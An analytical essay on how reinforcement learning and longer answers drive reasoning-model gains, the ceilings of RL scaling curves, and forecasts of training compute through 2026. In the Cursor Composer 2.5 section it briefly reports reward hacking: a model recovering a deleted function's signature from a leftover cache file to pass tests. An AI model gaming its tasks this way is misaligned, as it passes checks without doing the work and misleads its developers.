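Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training early reasoning models, while their best scores needed around 30 times as much compute per answer.

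These shares weaken the claim less than they seem to, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the extra tokens would not have raised its MATH score at all. If the training comes first, it adds 6 of the 34 points, or 18%. If the longer answers come first, they add nothing and the training adds all 34. The training's average share across the two orders is 59%. Ord's figures are the right ones for estimating what a capability costs to use, but they don't show that the training was unimportant.

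Both analyses also assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is its predecessor plus reasoning training. Anthropic called the version without long reasoning an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the equal pre-training losses it published in December 2026 are consistent with the assumption. If Anthropic had also improved the base model in other ways, the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length would be even smaller than Ord estimates. The pairings for OpenAI's models are less certain. Ho and Berg estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond, but they regard GPT-4o as a speculative starting point for o3, which OpenAI may have built on GPT-4.1.

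### Training long answers into shorter ones

A lab can also train a model to keep the benefit of long reasoning while writing less. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers but penalises long thinking. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. Once the penalty took effect, it learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. It then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

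If this works generally, some of the length of models' answers is needed only during training. Part of the gain that Ord credits to inference in one generation of models would then come from training in the next. Meta's post does not report how much accuracy the model kept when its answers were shortest, so the size of the effect is unclear.

OpenAI similarly found that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, can do many tasks with less explicit reasoning, according to 吕 (2026) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* ("After training on over 100,000 GPUs, OpenAI's new model still faces safety challenges"). But Astra also had a much larger pre-training run, and a better base model may need fewer steps to reach an answer.

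### What ten times more reinforcement learning buys

Ord used charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models to estimate the return on reinforcement learning. The o1 chart has one panel for training compute and one for inference compute, and each covers about a hundredfold increase. OpenAI removed the compute figures, but the slopes are still visible.

| What grew | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
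|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The slopes in the table, taken literally, imply 4,000 to 7,500 times as much reinforcement learning, so Ord's round number is a little high, but the order of magnitude is right.

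At these rates, ten times as much reinforcement learning has about the same effect as using three times as many tokens per answer. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 is consistent with this. On two other benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score, which would also be consistent if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had.

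Ord compares reinforcement learning with the jumps between earlier GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Two outside estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so one GPT-sized jump would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord calls this an educated guess, and much of it depends on scores from a single mathematics contest.

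At first, labs could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they had started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, an increase of only 9%. Getting the same improvement from longer answers would have tripled the compute needed for every answer.

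### A curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's lines cannot stay straight forever, since no score can exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to measure where such lines bend. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights learning from about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 training steps the model made 16 attempts at each one. They fitted the pass rate to this curve:

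pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the reinforcement-learning compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. The table uses that ceiling with invented values of 0.25 for R₀ and 1 for B:

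| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.3% | |
| 3 | 52.0% | 18.7 points |
| 30 | 59.8% | 7.8 points |
| 300 | 60.9% | 1.0 point |

A lab that had reached only the second row might expect another 19 points from its next tenfold increase but gain less than half that.

The forecasts worked well within the study. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Based on three repeated runs, the margin of error for the ceiling was about 0.02 either way.

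The ceiling depended on the model and the training setup. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a higher ceiling and passed the small model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. Longer outputs and larger batches also raised the ceiling, although both slowed early progress. In one early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau can therefore come from numerical imprecision, which a lab could mistake for the limit of its data or base model.

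The main limitation for the claim about data is that the formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues scaled compute by training on the same problems again. They tested one kind of curation, permanently dropping any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time. This raised the ceiling when tested alone, but mattered much less as part of the full recipe. They didn't test whether new and harder problems would raise the ceiling, and they leave the scaling of training data to future work.

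### Results from 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the bend is visible in advance. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a straight line and the ScaleRL curve to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

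Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the ScaleRL curve predicted. A lab could not have told from the early results which would happen. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically, at least in a simplified model of training, that a straight line and an S-shaped curve are nearly the same over a short enough range.

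Meta also reports straight-line growth for Muse Spark, both at one attempt per problem and at 16, with steady gains on tasks the model had not trained on. But Meta measured training in steps, which take more compute as a model's answers get longer. A line that is straight against steps may therefore flatten when plotted against compute.

Part of the disagreement about ceilings comes from how people measure performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games. The average game score was hard to extrapolate. They then treated each game level as a contest between two trained networks and calculated Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The ratings rose by about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held when extrapolated to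 a hundred times the compute. On the usual Elo scale, this means a network trained with ten times as much compute as another beats it on about four levels out of five.

An Elo rating has no maximum, whereas a pass rate has to flatten near 100%. Some apparent ceilings in language models' performance may therefore be caused only by the maximum score on the test. This doesn't explain ScaleRL's ceiling, which was well below 100%. Zheng and colleagues also found that the best network size did not grow smoothly in one of the games, and they argue against expecting a scaling law for every environment.

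Gains outside the training domain are even harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues found their forecasts much less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. They also gave one of Google's Gemma models the same mathematics training as the Qwen model, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

Finished reasoning models had a better record. Ho and Berg compared many pairs of models with and without reasoning, and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of benchmarks and gains of more than 5 points on most of the others. The benchmarks that showed almost no gain included creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken. How easily answers can be checked probably explains much of this pattern, but not all of it, since reasoning models also did well on a test of open-ended ideas. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the 10%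 figure probably understates the share of real work that reasoning training doesn't improve.

### More tasks on the same base model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has carried post-training unusually far. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so the improvement between them did not come from a new base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model learned to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, so Cursor chose and generated harder tasks as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

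In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild the feature and pass the original tests. The harder tasks also led to more elaborate cheating. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

This is good evidence that new tasks can extend gains that would otherwise level off. But Cursor also scaled up its training and introduced new methods, so the effect of the tasks can't be separated from the effects of those changes. One method inserts a short hint at the point where a long attempt went wrong, then trains the model to act without the hint as it would have with it.

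Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The company evidently does not expect post-training on Kimi K2.5 to be enough to meet its goals, though it may also want independence from another lab's base model.

### When post-training catches up

The cheap period of reinforcement learning had to be short. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, labs typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. It cites an estimate that post-training compute could then grow tenfold every four months. If pre-training stays constant, the ratio after t months is:

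post-training / pre-training = 0.01 × 10^(t/4)

| Months | Post-training compute as a share of pre-training | Total, if pre-training is 1 | Extra total compute from tripling post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | 2% |
| 4 | 10% | 1.10 | 18% |
| 8 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 12 | 1,000% | 11.00 | 182% |

After eight months, post-training takes up as much of the training budget as pre-training. Tripling post-training at the start adds almost nothing to the total budget, but tripling it once the two are equal doubles the total. A tenfold increase from that same point multiplies the total by 5.5.

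Changing the assumptions moves the date of parity by only a few months. Each tenfold increase takes three to five months, according to Epoch AI's joint essay with Google DeepMind staff, so parity would come six to ten months after the start. If pre-training also grows 4.5-fold a year, the eight-month estimate rises to about ten months. A lab that grew at these rates from September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released, would have reached parity in the spring or summer of 2025.

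xAI announced something close to parity that July. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says the company used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute it had used before. It also extended its checkable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many more subjects. Ord reads a chart from the launch as showing equal compute for the two stages, though xAI's announcement gives no totals.

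Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5 and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pre-training the base model. For Composer 2.5, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic in which about 85% of total compute went into Cursor's own additional training, which included some continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning.

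OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published comparable figures for their own models. In October 2025, Ord thought they were using almost as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. SemiAnalysis's chart of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic implies that post-training has since come to use far more than pre-training, but the chart's latest figures are projections.

Claims of parity may also confuse chip-hours with FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning performs half as many FLOP per chip-hour as pre-training. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training. If that share compares chip-hours, the same correction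 would lower it to about 2% in FLOP.

### How the forecasts turned out

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which had used more than GPT-5. It reasoned that OpenAI had kept GPT-5 small because it lacked the time, experiments and post-training data to do more. It also argued that post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the budget, and that OpenAI was about to get many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of data or RL environments could prove it wrong.

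The forecast was correct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) ("GPT-6 officially released") calls it the largest training run in the company's history. 吕 reports that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice president of research, said the company had used more than 100,000 chips for pre-training at its Stargate data centre in Texas. So the growth did not come only from post-training.

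OpenAI did not publish GPT-6's total training compute in FLOP. If 100,000 chips with the speed of Nvidia's H800 ran for 90 days at 15% to 35% of their peak, they would perform 1.2 to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips could double or triple that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its old trend of a hundredfold increase per generation. GPT-6, a full generation later, probably used close to that amount or less. On this estimate, training compute began growing again, but more slowly than under the old trend.

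Epoch AI also predicted that post-training could not keep its growth rate for much more than a year. No lab has published the figures needed to check this directly, but the prediction is almost certainly right. Another year at that rate would have meant a thousandfold increase. If a lab's reinforcement learning had already reached 10²⁵ FLOP, that increase would have taken it to 10²⁸, many times the estimate for GPT-6's whole pre-training run.

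Ord's October 2025 forecast was less accurate. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, after which scaling would no longer be cheap. Ord estimated that labs had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By Ord's conversion, this increase produced roughly one GPT-sized jump, and another would need a million times the total training compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

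Ord's arithmetic still looks sound. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that more reinforcement-learning compute was still producing major gains, but those gains were within the one further jump that Ord had allowed for. Ord also concluded more broadly that, with pre-training stalled, labs might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. OpenAI's larger runs and falling losses in 2026 count strongly against that conclusion, and Ord was too pessimistic mainly about pre-training.

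Others predicted that reinforcement learning would be a one-time gain. If they meant that capability would jump once and then grow at its old, slower pace, they were wrong up to November 2026, since the main indices kept rising at the faster rate. The prediction could also mean that pre-training would replace reinforcement learning as the main source of growth. OpenAI's record fits that reading fairly well, but Anthropic's fits it less well, because some of Claude's gains in 2026 came with almost no change in loss. The 2025 essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* made this second prediction, and the larger pre-training run for GPT-6 is what we would expect if it were right.

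### Forecasts that rely on training compute

Many forecasts of AI progress estimate how much training compute labs will have and convert it into capability. The shift to reinforcement learning makes that conversion unreliable. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute always adds 15 points on some test, that increase raises total training compute by 9% when reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when it starts equal to pre-training compute. Measured against the logarithm of total compute, the return on the same 15 points is about twenty times smaller in the second case.

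A forecaster using data from 2024 and 2025 would therefore see capability rising much faster than compute could explain, and would probably call the difference algorithmic progress. That would be partly right, but Ho and Berg's tenfold gain arrived with the first reasoning models and need not repeat. Spread over two years, it looks like an extra factor of 3.2 a year. Patel and Han's figure for public pre-training recipes was only 1.57 times a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about five years. Treating the arrival of reasoning models as a steady trend would make later forecasts predict far too much progress unless new methods of similar value keep appearing.

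The ceiling of one model's reinforcement-learning curve shouldn't be treated as the limit for AI. Shen and colleagues point out that studies of reinforcement learning usually take the starting model as given. A better base model can raise the whole curve, as the larger model in ScaleRL did, and harder tasks may do the same. A forecast therefore needs separate estimates for pre-training, reinforcement learning and the supply of tasks, and must account for how they affect one another.

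Forecasters also need to state how much compute the model may use per answer. Two forecasters can agree about a model's training but differ by 28 points on MATH because one assumes short answers and the other assumes long ones. For economic forecasts, the price of long answers matters as much as the score, since a capability that costs 30 times more per use will spread more slowly.

The size of the final training run may be the wrong compute figure to use, as GPT-5's smaller run suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to a projected $9 billion. A lab's total research compute would have better indicated the direction of progress, though it would not have shown whether the next gain would come from pre-training or post-training.
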